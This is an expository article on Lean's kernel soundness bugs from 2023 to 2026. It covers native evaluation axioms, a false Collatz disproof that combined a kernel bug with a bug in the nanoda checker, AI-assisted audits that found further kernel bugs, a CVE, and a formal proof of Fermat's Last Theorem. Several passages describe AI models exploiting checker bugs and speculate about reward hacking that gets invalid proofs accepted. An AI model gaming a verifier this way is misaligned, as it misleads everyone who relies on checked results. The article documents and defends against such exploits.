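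Carneiro and the mathematician Sébastien Gouëzel wondered whether at least the small problems could go through the kernel. Böving said he had hardly seen any small ones. Problems from research and industry produced circuits with hundreds to millions of nodes, and their lookup tables could have hundreds of thousands of entries. He estimated that sending small cases through the kernel would help perhaps 0.1% of users. Carneiro pointed out that mathlib did not use the tactic, so the library provided no evidence either way.

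Böving has the stronger argument on speed, and his point about fixed code is also strong. All three contradictions in the core library required a caller to supply a position outside the array or string. Someone writing a proof can do that freely with `native_decide`, but has far less control over the calls that `bv_decide` makes. Carneiro replied that a reader who sees only the finished proof cannot tell whether `bv_decide` or something else invoked the native evaluation, and so cannot know that the code that ran was the reviewed code.

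Verifying the compiler would solve much of this problem, but Böving said the developers did not want to do it because they would have to repair the proofs every time they changed the compiler. He thought it more realistic to build a separate engine for fast computation that people could trust.

### Mathlib's ban

Mathlib does not accept `native_decide`. Mathlib's *Linter against deprecated syntax* explains that the tactic trusts the entire compiler, which is so large and complicated that it is "probably possible" to prove False with it. In May 2025, Rothgang (2025) noted in the thread *Linter for native_decide* that the library's automatic checks did not look for the tactic, and wrote a linter, a program that flags unwanted code. Others in the thread preferred to check the axioms of the whole library, because an author can request native evaluation in more than one way.

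The ban makes little difference to most mathematicians. Buzzard also refuses `native_decide` in his own project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, and admitted in Meiburg's thread that this was "very cheap" because the proof is conceptual rather than computational. During the 2023 discussion of Yoshida's bug, another mathematician, Patrick Massot, dismissed the subject as irrelevant to mathematics, where in his view nobody would encounter an array.

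By December 2025, GasStationManager had found the `native_decide` tactic in proofs by several AI systems, including Aristotle, Kimina Prover and Claude Opus 4.5. Most of these uses were harmless calculations of small cases. GasStationManager built a Claude Code agent to replace them with proofs that the kernel could check in full. The agent eventually succeeded in every case tried, including Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This suggests that the AI systems had often used native evaluation where they did not need it. The Lean developer Kim Morrison wanted the owners of such systems to turn the tactic off by default.

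### How Lean reports trust in compiled code

Lean originally marked native evaluation with two axioms, `Lean.ofReduceBool` for yes-or-no answers and `Lean.ofReduceNat` for numbers. In October 2023 Carneiro showed that compiled code could influence a proof without either of them, so that `#print axioms` listed no axioms for a proof of False. This was more serious than a mismatch in one array function because a careful reader would have had no warning. In version 4.2.0-rc2, the developers added a third axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, and made the kernel's link to compiled code depend on it.

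In the first draft, the new axiom stated False. This was meant to be frank about the risk, but anyone could have used the axiom directly to prove anything, and Carneiro soon observed that "the robots" had found it very effective. The developers changed it to state True, which can be proved without an axiom, so `Lean.trustCompiler` added nothing to Lean's logic and served only as a label. Mathlib's daily check with the external checker nanoda could therefore safely permit it. Hanson (2026) was puzzled by this setting in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?*. The label turned up because two definitions in Lean's core mention it, even though no proof in mathlib used native evaluation. The check did not permit `Lean.ofReduceBool`, so it would still have caught a proof by `native_decide`.

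The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.23.0* (2025) describes a bug, fixed in #8842, that made Lean's list of the axioms behind a theorem leave out any that only other axioms referred to. The list for a theorem proved by `native_decide` could therefore omit `Lean.trustCompiler`. A report that Carneiro posted four months before the fix includes `Lean.ofReduceBool` but not `Lean.trustCompiler`, while Breitner's later example includes both. Anyone who compared Carneiro's list with the three standard axioms would still have seen an extra entry, but a search for `Lean.trustCompiler` would have found nothing.

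Even a complete axiom report listed the same general axioms for every computation. Carneiro objected to `bv_decide` largely because this made good and bad uses look alike in a large project. He suggested a separate axiom for the tactic, but Böving objected that anyone else could use that axiom too. Böving then proposed that Lean print the expression it had evaluated. Carneiro had already built an example to defeat such checks, in which every definition looked harmless when printed but the compiler had run something else.

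Lean changed to one axiom per computation on 27 March, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0* (2026). This deals with the confusion in honest projects, but neither the axiom nor its name records which replaced functions the compiled code used, the information Carneiro had asked for. Nothing in the axiom list of the Trail of Bits proof pointed to the faulty string function.

The new names let people treat the two tactics differently. Axiom Math, which runs an online service for checking Lean proofs, has added an option, off by default, to accept the axioms that `bv_decide` generates, for Lean 4.29.0 and later. According to The Lean Language Reference, the developers removed the old `Lean.trustCompiler` machinery in version 4.35.0.

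## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, July 2026

In July 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel led it to accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. The contradictions in Lean's array and string functions had come from compiled code, and printing a proof's axioms showed whether it relied on that code. Printing the axioms of the Collatz disproof did not reveal the kernel bug.

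The conjecture is about a simple procedure. Take a positive whole number. If it is even, halve it; if it is odd, triple it and add 1. Then do the same to the result, and keep going. Starting from 6, this gives

6 → 3 → 10 → 5 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1.

Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually reaches 1. The sequence from 27 climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to get there. Google DeepMind's page *Collatz conjecture* states in Lean that for every n greater than 0, there is some number of steps after which the result is 1. Disproving this means showing that some starting number never reaches 1, either because its sequence enters a loop that doesn't include 1 or because it grows without limit.

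Nobody has found a counterexample in nearly a century of looking. But Paulson (2026) points out in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that language models had recently become quite good at finding counterexamples to conjectures, so a report that this one had been disproved was not absurd.

### A disproof with no axioms

Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which he had produced with the help of AI, in a public code repository on 25 July. It contained no `sorry`, and according to *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), Lean reported that it depended on no axioms. That is a little odd for a major theorem, but a reader checking for axioms beyond the three standard ones would have found none.

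Kumar seems to have known what he was publishing. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post written with Thomas, Max says that Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" in the launch of his company. The company uses Candle, a formally verified proof checker that Kumar co-wrote, so a fake theorem in Lean was good publicity for it. De Moura's postmortem suggests that an AI model did much of the work, since Kumar could not say for certain what the model had read beforehand. Both accounts can be true if the model did the searching and Kumar understood the result before he published it.

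On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it as issue #14576. De Moura had a fix, #14577, within an hour. Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements before the team merged it. Max says that everyone who reviewed the Collatz disproof, including Anthropic's model Claude, could spot the cheat in it.

The conjecture is still open, as noted on ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on mathematics. The note appears beside a September 2026 result on the same problem, which has a checked Lean formalization. The result shows that at least a fixed fraction of starting numbers reach 1 quickly, with the number of steps at most about 10.46 times the natural logarithm of the starting number.

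### The argument that the kernel did not check

The error was in how the kernel handled inductive types, which Lean uses for most kinds of data. To define an inductive type, an author specifies its constructors, the permitted ways of building a value. The natural numbers have two constructors, 0 and the successor operation. Lists also have two, the empty list and an operation that puts an element in front of an existing list.

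A list type has a parameter for the kind of thing the list holds. The second constructor uses the parameter, because the new element has to be of that kind. A type can also have a parameter that no constructor uses, which programmers call a phantom parameter. For example, a programmer might define a type of measurements with the unit as a parameter, so that a length in metres and a length in feet have different types and nobody can add them by accident. The constructor stores only a number, so the unit is part of the type but not of the data.

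The last ingredient is nesting, in which a type's own definition places it inside another inductive type. For example, a family tree might consist of a name and a list of smaller family trees, one for each child, so the definition of "tree" contains "list of trees". The kernel replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type, in effect a copy of the list type that can hold only trees, and then checks the rewritten definition.

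This works for lists because the copy's constructor mentions trees, so the kernel still checks that part. No constructor mentions a phantom parameter, so whatever the author had written in that position disappeared from the copy, and the kernel never checked it. De Moura explains that someone could put an expression there that breaks the typing rules and use it to get the kernel to accept a proof of False.

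The kernel relies on every definition it has accepted being well typed, so a single ill-typed expression can make it treat a value of one type as a value of another. That other type can be False, and any statement can be proved from a value of False.

The fix makes the kernel also check the arguments for phantom parameters. Arthur Adjedj then raised a related case, in which the argument has the right type but is a fixed value instead of the definition's own parameter. According to Lean's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"*, there is no known way to prove False from that example. The developers fixed it anyway with a second change, released on 21 August in *Lean 4.33.1* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026).

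### An error in the program or in the logic

De Moura wrote in his postmortem that this was "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". The theory is the set of rules that a kernel is supposed to enforce. Those rules require every argument to have the right type, whether or not a constructor uses it, but the kernel's code didn't check one case. The fix only had to add the missing check. It didn't affect people who write ordinary Lean, because the elaborator was already checking these arguments.

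A flaw in the theory would be much worse, because the rules themselves would allow a contradiction and every correctly written checker would accept it. To fix the flaw, the developers would have to change or withdraw a rule that genuine theorems might depend on.

De Moura is right about this bug. No sensible version of the rules would admit an ill-typed expression, and the external checker nanoda, which implements the same logic, did check the argument. But the theory is less settled here than the distinction suggests. Carneiro's proof that Lean's logic is consistent predates Lean 4's nested types, and de Moura says the newer proof under way in lean4lean does not cover inductive types yet. Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative, would like Lean to have a type theory that someone could write down, so that the rules are not simply "whatever the kernel accepts".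 Until it has one, a stranger case than this could be hard to classify.

Paulson, one of the original developers of the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks nested types should not be in a kernel. Isabelle's kernel implements only a few basic principles. Its developers construct inductive types and recursive functions from those principles by ordinary proof, outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson borrows a remark from Bertrand Russell, who compared postulating what one wants to theft and recommended honest toil instead.

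The argument is persuasive here, because the faulty code existed only to support a convenience that Isabelle provides by other means. But Paulson concedes that the work is "like breaking rocks", that Isabelle has had soundness bugs of its own, and that he isn't sure why logics like Lean's cannot build these features from something simpler. Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models is a step in that direction. It translates Lean's inductive types into simpler forms so that a checker for a simpler logic can confirm them.

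### Why nanoda accepted the disproof too

Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, the main external checker for Lean, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. This was the most alarming part of the affair, because people run a second checker to catch mistakes in the first.

The two programs had different bugs, and nanoda's involved projections. A projection takes one field out of a structure, such as the first coordinate of a pair, and includes the name of the structure's type. nanoda did not check that name. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. The copy of nanoda that accepted the disproof was a week old, and a current one would have rejected it.

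The kernel's bug made it much easier to get one proof past two checkers with unrelated bugs, which would otherwise seem very unlikely. The kernel ignored one position in the definition, so an attacker could fill that position with whatever the other checker wrongly accepted. Kumar's proof had a bad projection there. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) makes the same point in general terms and advises anyone dealing with malicious proofs to update nanoda along with Lean. The notes add that the bug worked even against comparator, Lean's tool for judging proofs from untrusted sources.

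De Moura and Paulson drew opposite lessons from this. Paulson wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. He has long thought it unnecessary to store complete proofs for rechecking, and he compared the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first car breaks down that the spare doesn't work either. De Moura replied in effect two days later that independent checking still works, since the attack needed two distinct bugs, but that users have to keep both programs up to date. He also reported that an AI-assisted audit had just found more mistakes in the kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. This only partly answers Paulson, because the audit, rather than a routine run of nanoda, uncovered those mistakes.

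Carneiro's lean4lean is a separate program, but it would not have caught the bug, because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's and had the same gap. The proof that lean4lean is correct was unfinished for inductive types. De Moura says that anyone trying to finish it would have found the bug. That is very likely true, since nobody can prove that a checker admits only well-typed definitions if it skips part of them.

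The Lean developers have added the bad definition to the Kernel Arena, a public site that runs many checkers on the same tests. In the results for Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, 15 of the 19 entries reject it, including the current official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. The official kernel from version 4.28.0 accepts it. The developers also changed the public comparator website to run nanoda by default, and they now follow nanoda's updates daily.

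### Coincidence, or something the model had read

nanoda's fault became public only days before Kumar's proof took advantage of it. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that strong models capable of finding this kind of bug had only just become available, which would explain why the discoveries came so close together.

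Some evidence supports Breitner's idea. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), dated 22 July, describes a fix for a different soundness bug in the kernel, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. More reports followed in August. De Moura expected this, and Brossard quotes him as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

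However, Breitner's hypothesis explains why two bugs surfaced in the same fortnight, but not how one proof came to use both. To produce that proof, the model must have either read about nanoda's bug or found it independently, perhaps by testing its attempts against a copy of nanoda. Even if it had read the report, it still had to find the kernel bug and recognize that the two could be combined. The case is therefore good evidence that a model could help exploit Lean's kernel in July 2026, but weaker evidence that it could defeat two checkers without hints.

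### The request for a CVE number

On 2 August, Jonathan Brossard wrote to oss-security, a public mailing list about the security of open-source software, to ask for a CVE. A CVE is a number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities that many organisations use to decide what to update.

In the message, Brossard argued that an unsound proof checker is a security problem as well as a mathematical one. Some certification schemes for products such as smart cards and aircraft electronics call for formal verification at their highest levels. Brossard wrote that a manufacturer that had used Lean for this could not rely on those proofs until it had rechecked them with a repaired kernel. A malicious package could also pass a false proof to every project that builds on it. Brossard named no certified product that depends on Lean. Brossard also complained that Lean had no published security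 policy and no private channel for reporting vulnerabilities.

One practical statement in it was wrong. Brossard wrote that no stable release contained the fix and told readers to install a nightly build, an automatic snapshot of unfinished work. The release notes show that a stable version with the fix was already five days old:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July | Lean 4.32.0, a stable release |
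| 22 July | Lean 4.32.1, a stable release |
| 25 July | Kumar publishes the "disproof" |
| 28 July | Gopinathan reports the bug; Lean 4.32.2, a stable release, contains the fix |
| 1 August | De Moura's postmortem says that new patch releases are out |
| 2 August | Brossard writes that no stable release has the fix |

The mistake probably came from testing an old version. Brossard demonstrated the bug on Lean 4.31.0 and called that version the latest stable release at the time of the exploit. But according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.0* (2026), version 4.32.0 was released on 13 July, twelve days before Kumar's repository appeared.

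The request succeeded, and the security company VulnCheck assigned the bug the number CVE-2026-72844. NVD's *CVE-2026-72844 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, dates the record to 20 August. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* correctly lists the affected versions as everything before 4.32.2 and the first release candidate for 4.33.0.

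Brossard had rated the severity as high, at 7.1 out of 10, and VulnCheck rated it as medium, at 6.8. They used different versions of the scoring system, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Brossard also counted the harm to other systems that rely on Lean's proofs, while VulnCheck recorded no effect beyond Lean itself. Brossard's view seems closer to how people use a proof checker, since a false proof mostly harms whoever relies on the theorem.

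VulnCheck's title is also misleading. It refers to mismatched projections, and the description begins by saying that Lean's kernel does not check for them. In de Moura's account the failure to check projections was nanoda's bug, while the kernel's bug was the unchecked argument, which VulnCheck's description mentions second. Lean's own test describes the projection as "merely the payload". (The developers did later tighten the way the kernel compares projections, but the Lean Language Reference lists that change as hardening and not as the repair of a soundness bug.)

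### Whether to restrict metaprogramming

Thomas reports that if the bad definition is written as ordinary Lean source, the elaborator rejects it before it gets to the kernel. Kumar's proof used a metaprogram to send the definition to the kernel directly. During the public discussion of the bug, someone therefore suggested removing or restricting metaprogramming, so that this kind of attack would be impossible to express.

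De Moura calls the idea misguided, because soundness cannot depend on restrictions in the untrusted elaborator. An attacker can bypass the elaborator by directly writing a file in `.olean`, the format Lean uses to save processed files, or by altering the computer's memory while Lean is running. The kernel therefore has to reject ill-typed definitions itself, in a separate process.

This is convincing as far as the kernel is concerned, but metaprogramming creates other dangers, and Max and Thomas describe several. For example, a file can change what the word `theorem` does, or run code that writes to the disk as soon as another file imports it. These dangers would remain even if the kernel were perfect, and they are a reason to isolate untrusted code, which de Moura also wants.

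Thomas adds that metaprogramming is useful for defence. An investigator can write a short program that turns every definition in a suspicious proof back into source code and lists the ones that Lean then rejects. That test would have singled out the bad definition in the Collatz proof. Lean's editor also shows an error when someone tries to inspect that definition interactively.

Max is less confident that people will keep catching such proofs, and has bet Thomas $256 on it. Max wins if, within a year of their post, an AI-generated Lean proof passes comparator and its flaw goes undetected for at least 48 hours while two or more experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it. Thomas expects that there will be more soundness bugs and that AI models will exploit them, but is betting that Lean's users will find the flaw in time.

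## Kernel errors found with AI models, July to September 2026

Three days before Kumar published the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, Lean's developers released a fix for another kernel error, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Over the next month, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's models to find six more soundness bugs and possibly a seventh.

### Hulin's bug and the shared process

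Hulin's report, issue #14484, was about free variables. While Lean is building a proof, it uses a free variable as a temporary name for something assumed, like the n in "let n be a whole number". A finished proof should have none, because a leftover free variable would make it rest on an assumption that its statement doesn't mention. The kernel already rejected leftover free variables in definitions and theorems but, as the Lean Language Reference explains, not in opaque declarations, which are definitions whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. The fix, #14498, added the missing check.

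A malicious metaprogram could use the gap to get a proof of False past the kernel, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, with access to the same memory. According to the Lean Language Reference, this opened no new route of attack, because a metaprogram in that position already has "other, blunter, ways" to make Lean accept a bad proof. For example, it could tamper with the kernel's memory.

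The bug did not affect comparator, which passes the finished proof as a plain data file to a kernel in a separate process. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes this file as an inert channel through which an attacker cannot run code. The file format presumably cannot express a leftover free variable either.

The developers' argument holds for people who check strangers' proofs with comparator. It is less reassuring for someone who opens a stranger's file in the editor, because it implies that the blue check marks never protected anyone from a malicious file. The developers still released version 4.32.1 on 22 July for this one bug, so they evidently thought it was urgent.

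### OpenAI's first audit

According to de Moura, Selsam helped the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, with "an AI specialized in cybersecurity". De Moura's postmortem on the Collatz bug links to six fixes for the bugs found this way. All six are numbered after the Collatz report of 28 July, and the postmortem is dated 1 August, so the developers opened them within about four days. De Moura says that an attacker could reach these bugs only through metaprogramming and that nanoda caught every one.

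The notes for version 4.33.0 in the Lean Language Reference list these six fixes among twelve changes to the kernel and its surroundings. For each definite or possible soundness bug, they specify whether it affects users of comparator:

| Label in the release notes | Change | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness bug, affects comparator | #14577: unchecked arguments in nested types | Kumar (the Collatz bug) |
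| Soundness bug, affects comparator | #14613: type levels that may turn out to be `Prop` | Selsam |
| Soundness bug, does not affect comparator | #14498: free variables in opaque declarations | Hulin |
| Soundness bug, does not affect comparator | #14609: an error in the module system | Selsam |
| Soundness bug, does not affect comparator | #14616: names that clash with the kernel's own | Selsam |
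| Possible soundness issue, does not affect comparator | #14607: more checks for free variables | Selsam |
| Not a known soundness bug | #14608 and #14615: stricter handling of levels | Selsam |
| Hardening | #14621, #14631, #14632 and #14633 | Not stated |

A count of twelve kernel fixes would therefore exaggerate the problem. Five of them repaired definite soundness bugs, and only two of those could get a false proof past comparator. Even then, the notes say, running a checker such as nanoda alongside the official kernel gave protection. (The Collatz proof had got past nanoda only by using a separate bug in an old copy.)

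The most serious of Selsam's six finds was #14613. Lean arranges types in levels because a type that was a member of itself would lead to a paradox. The lowest level, `Prop`, contains statements. An author can write a level as a formula with variables, whose values may determine whether the level is `Prop`. The kernel has special rules for `Prop`, so it has to recognise every formula that might equal `Prop`, but it missed some.

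The name clash in #14616 involved the auxiliary types that the kernel creates when it processes nested types. Their names contain `_nested`, and the kernel now rejects user definitions that use such names. #14608 was among the least harmful errors and affected only functions marked `partial` (code that may never finish) or `unsafe` (code that steps outside Lean's logic).

Selsam later reported three more ways to prove False, and the release notes credit OpenAI's "internal models" with finding them. The developers released the fixes in Lean 4.33.1 on 21 August and included them again in 4.34.0 on 14 September. According to the Lean Language Reference, all three require a deliberately constructed input. They matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, but a team that only runs its own code would not encounter them.

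### Equality tests that depended on their order

The kernel constantly tests whether two expressions are definitionally equal, as it did with 2 + 2 and 4. A "yes" is reliable, but a "no" may only mean that the kernel failed to find the steps connecting the two expressions. For three expressions v0, v1 and v2, the test can therefore return "yes" for v0 and v1, "yes" for v1 and v2, and "no" for v0 and v2, even though the two "yes" results imply that v0 and v2 are equal.

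To avoid repeating work, the kernel stored its "yes" results in a union-find structure, which merges equal items into groups. According to the Lean Language Reference, this caused #14806. The kernel got "no" if it tested v0 against v2 first, but "yes" if it had already tested v0 against v1 and v1 against v2, because those tests had put all three in one group.

The extra "yes" was correct, because v0 and v2 were equal. The harm arose because the kernel got different results at different moments. For every inductive type, the kernel generates a recursor, a general-purpose function for recursion and induction. The recursor for the natural numbers takes a result for 0 and a way of getting from the result for n to the result for n + 1, and produces a result for every number. A recursor's type specifies what its user must supply, and its computation rules specify how to work out the result. The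 crafted input made the kernel generate a recursor whose type and rule did not match, and this led to a proof of False.

The kernel now stores each tested pair separately, so the result no longer depends on earlier tests. It also checks the recursors it generates, which it previously installed without checking. This check (#14808) must confirm that each rule produces the type specified by the recursor, because a rule with a missing part still produces something with a valid type.

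After the report, an OpenAI agent produced two different exploits based on the issue. nanoda and Breitner's lean-inductive-models each caught both. The notes give no result for lean4lean.

### A "no" where the kernel should have rejected the input

The bug in #14807 affected a safeguard that Lean needs because it treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. For example, the statement that some whole number is greater than 2 can be proved with either 3 or 5. If Lean allowed people to extract the number from a proof, the equality of these two proofs would imply that 3 = 5. The kernel prevents this by restricting projections from a structure that is a proof.

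Before applying the restriction, the kernel checks whether a value is a proof by calculating the level of its type. The old test returned "yes" if the level was `Prop` and "no" otherwise. Sometimes the calculation got stuck and produced no level, which means the input is malformed and the kernel should have rejected it. Instead, the test returned "no" and the kernel skipped the restriction, so someone could take ordinary data out of a proof and derive `False`. The new test stops with an error in this case.

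nanoda accepted the false proof as well, according to The Lean Language Reference. The developers believe that lean4lean does not have the bug. This is more worrying than the Collatz case in one respect. The Collatz proof had to combine two unrelated errors, whereas here two separately written kernels seem to have made the same one. The roles of the external checkers were also reversed, since lean4lean had shared the official kernel's gap in the Collatz case and nanoda had not. Neither could safely replace the other.

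The official kernel contained the mistake in two places. The file that handles inductive types had its own copy of the old test, despite a comment there that the code should use the shared one. The developers had to fix the copy separately, in #14843.

### A counter that overflowed

The fault behind #14838 was in Lean's runtime. The runtime keeps a reference count for each object in memory, the number of places that still use it, and releases the memory when the count falls to zero. The counter has 32 bits, enough for about 4.3 billion different values, and past its limit it wraps around to the other end of its range. The count is then wrong, and the runtime can release an object that is still in use.

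The official kernel is built on this runtime. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make a counter wrap, cause a use-after-free in the kernel, and use that to prove False. The attack presumably needed so much memory because the references take up space. That would rule out many laptops, but 18 GB is modest for a server that checks proofs.

The Lean Language Reference says that the runtime now freezes an object whose reference count overflows, an approach borrowed from the programming language Koka. The runtime never releases a frozen object, which wastes a little memory but is safe. Kernels that don't use the Lean runtime, such as nanoda, were unaffected. lean4lean is written in Lean, so it does use the runtime, but the notes do not record whether anyone tried the attack on it.

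The Trail of Bits bug also included a use-after-free in the runtime, and extremely large numbers triggered both faults. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.1* (2026) describes an April fix, #13392, for a similar error in a routine that reads from files. The calculation of how much memory to reserve could overflow, and the program could then write past the end of that memory. The developers added checks to the other calculations of this kind, but the reference counter was a different mechanism and kept its flaw until August.

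Only the counter bug is reported to have made the kernel accept a false proof. Trail of Bits built its proof on the string function's wrong answer, not on the memory fault, and Lean recorded that answer as a visible axiom. Corruption inside the kernel may not leave such a record. This difference helps explain why the August patch release included the counter fix, while users of stable versions waited until September for the string fixes.

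Nobody has reported turning the string function's memory fault into a false proof. A metaprogram could have triggered the fault in the kernel's own process, but that situation had already come up with Hulin's bug, and a metaprogram running there has easier ways to produce a false proof.

### Large numbers in the kernel

Two further changes in the August patch concern the kernel's shortcut for arithmetic. Lean calculates with large numbers using GMP, a widely used library from outside the Lean project. The Lean Language Reference warns that versions of GMP before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had been using 6.1.2. The developers now require 6.3.0. They list the change as hardening because they report no false proof that used the old library, although by their description one was possible.

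They also limited each number the kernel computes to 128 MB, enough for more than 300 million digits. Previously, a very short proof could make the kernel compute a number that filled many gigabytes.

### Changes after 4.34.0

De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's kernel. The post, dated 15 October, is mainly about defences in version 4.35.0 and describes no new soundness bug. One defence, aimed at errors like the counter overflow, is a new command that can recheck a project with a variant of the official kernel. This variant stops when it detects memory corruption, whereas the normal kernel might silently give a wrong answer.

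Anthropic's model Claude has also helped build a replacement kernel, con-leche, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. The kernel comes with a proof of its consistency, which de Moura says eliminates programming mistakes in its implementation. Those would include the order-dependent equality test and the faulty test for `Prop`, but not the counter bug, because con-leche is written in Lean and relies on the same runtime.

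Arthur Adjedj is reworking the official kernel. His changes could introduce new errors, so Breitner is making the same changes in con-leche and repairing its proof as the work proceeds. If a change made the logic unsound, Breitner should be unable to repair the proof.

### More errors or more searching

Between July and September, the release notes described eight definite soundness bugs, including the counter overflow. Selsam reported six of them. Hulin and Kumar found the other two, also with AI's help. Carneiro noted that Lean 3's kernel had no recorded soundness bugs.

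Some of the difference probably comes from Lean 4 having more errors. Carneiro lists nested inductive types and built-in projections among the kernel features added in Lean 4. The Collatz bug and the clash of names both involved nested types, and the faulty test for `Prop` mattered because of projections.

But Carneiro had already described these features in 2024, so they don't explain why the reports arrived within about a month. The better explanation is that people started searching with much stronger tools. This also makes Lean 3's clean record less impressive, because nobody had done a comparable search of its kernel.

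The number of remaining errors is hard to estimate. If independent searches keep finding the same bugs, there are probably few left. Selsam's reports did not repeat Hulin's or Kumar's, but this is little evidence that many remain, because the developers had already fixed Hulin's bug and were fixing Kumar's at about the time of the first audit. The release notes also omit how long OpenAI's models searched and how many of their reports were false alarms.

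Selsam's later finds, which were more serious than most of the earlier ones, are the best clue to how many errors the first audit missed. The developers had just repaired six mistakes and hardened the code around them, but Selsam still used the models to find three ways to prove False, one of which also worked on nanoda. This suggests that the first audit missed many errors, although OpenAI may also have used a stronger model the second time.

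Max, who is betting that a flawed AI proof will get past Lean's experts, raises another possibility in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*: OpenAI's models may have found some of the bugs through reward hacking. Developers often train a model by rewarding it for completing a task, and reward hacking is when the model finds a way to get the reward without doing the task. If the reward depends on Lean accepting a proof, a model could get it by using a kernel bug to make Lean accept an invalid one.

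The published accounts suggest that the search for these errors was deliberate. De Moura describes the first audit as help for the Lean FRO, and the notes for 4.34.0 attribute the later finds to "AI adversarial testing". But if Max's suspicion is right about even one of them, any company that trains models on Lean proofs may be searching for kernel bugs without intending to, and may not notice when a model finds one.

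## Anthropic's genuine formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's model Claude wrote its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem between 7 and 17 August 2026, while Lean's developers were repairing the kernel errors that OpenAI's models had found. This is the 13-million-line proof that the Trail of Bits post jokes about. Anthropic announced it on 4 September. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize the same theorem, wrote on his blog, Xena, that the proof completed a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalize.

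### The statement in Lean

The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number greater than 2. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, reproduces the Lean version from Anthropic's files. Slightly rearranged, it amounts to this:

```
theorem fermat_last_theorem (a b c n : ℕ)
    (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0) (hc : c > 0) (hn : n > 2) :
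    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Here ℕ stands for the natural numbers. The names beginning with `h` are labels for assumptions, so `hn` is the assumption that n is greater than 2, and the other three make a, b and c positive. The conclusion comes after the last colon. (The assumption about c is redundant, because two positive numbers cannot add up to zero, but it matches the usual wording.)

The assumptions about a and b are necessary because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. In a later post on Xena, Buzzard gives a version that leaves out all three positivity assumptions. That version looks right at a glance, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

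### From a counterexample to a contradiction

Claude's proof follows the argument of Wiles and Richard Taylor, as Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor set it out in 1995. Lean's *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* describes the first step as showing that any counterexample leads to one whose exponent is an odd prime p. The numbers in aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ are then used to build a Frey curve, an elliptic curve with an equation such as y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). Certain points on the curve give rise to a Galois representation, which records how the symmetries of algebraic numbers rearrange those points. A theorem of Barry Mazur's shows that this representation is irreducible, meaning it contains no smaller representation. Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular, meaning it corresponds to a highly symmetric function called a modular form. He starts from the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, a known result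 for the prime 3, and switches to the prime 5 where 3 does not work. Kenneth Ribet's level-lowering theorem then produces a modular form of level 2, the level being a number that limits which forms are possible. No form of the required kind exists at level 2, so there is no counterexample.

Buzzard notes in his Xena post that the part based on Mazur's work covers only p of at least 17. The argument needs a certain element to have order greater than 1, and its order is the numerator of (p − 1)/12 in lowest terms. This is 4 for p = 17 but only 1 for p = 13, so the argument fails there. The theorem still has no gap, because a team of six had already formalized a proof in Lean for the regular primes, which a nineteenth-century method can handle and which include every odd prime below 37.

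### Eleven days and 13 million lines

By Anthropic's count, Claude proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them. The files also contain about 533,000 supporting lemmas. They total 13 million lines, of which about 10.5 million are not generated boilerplate. That total excludes mathlib, which is less than a fifth as long.

Dozens of Claude agents worked in parallel, using an internal model that Anthropic calls roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and produced about six billion tokens. People sometimes suggested priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics during the run, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. The agents built on a lot of human work, including mathlib, Buzzard's project and the earlier proof for regular primes. They adapted 106 of the files from the last two.

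The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating well. Anthropic then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph of which theorem statements depend on which others. An agent can prove a theorem by assuming the statements it depends on, while other agents work on those. The platform marks a theorem as proved only once everything it depends on has a proof. An agent proved the last open statement at 10 pm on 17 August, and within seconds the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved.

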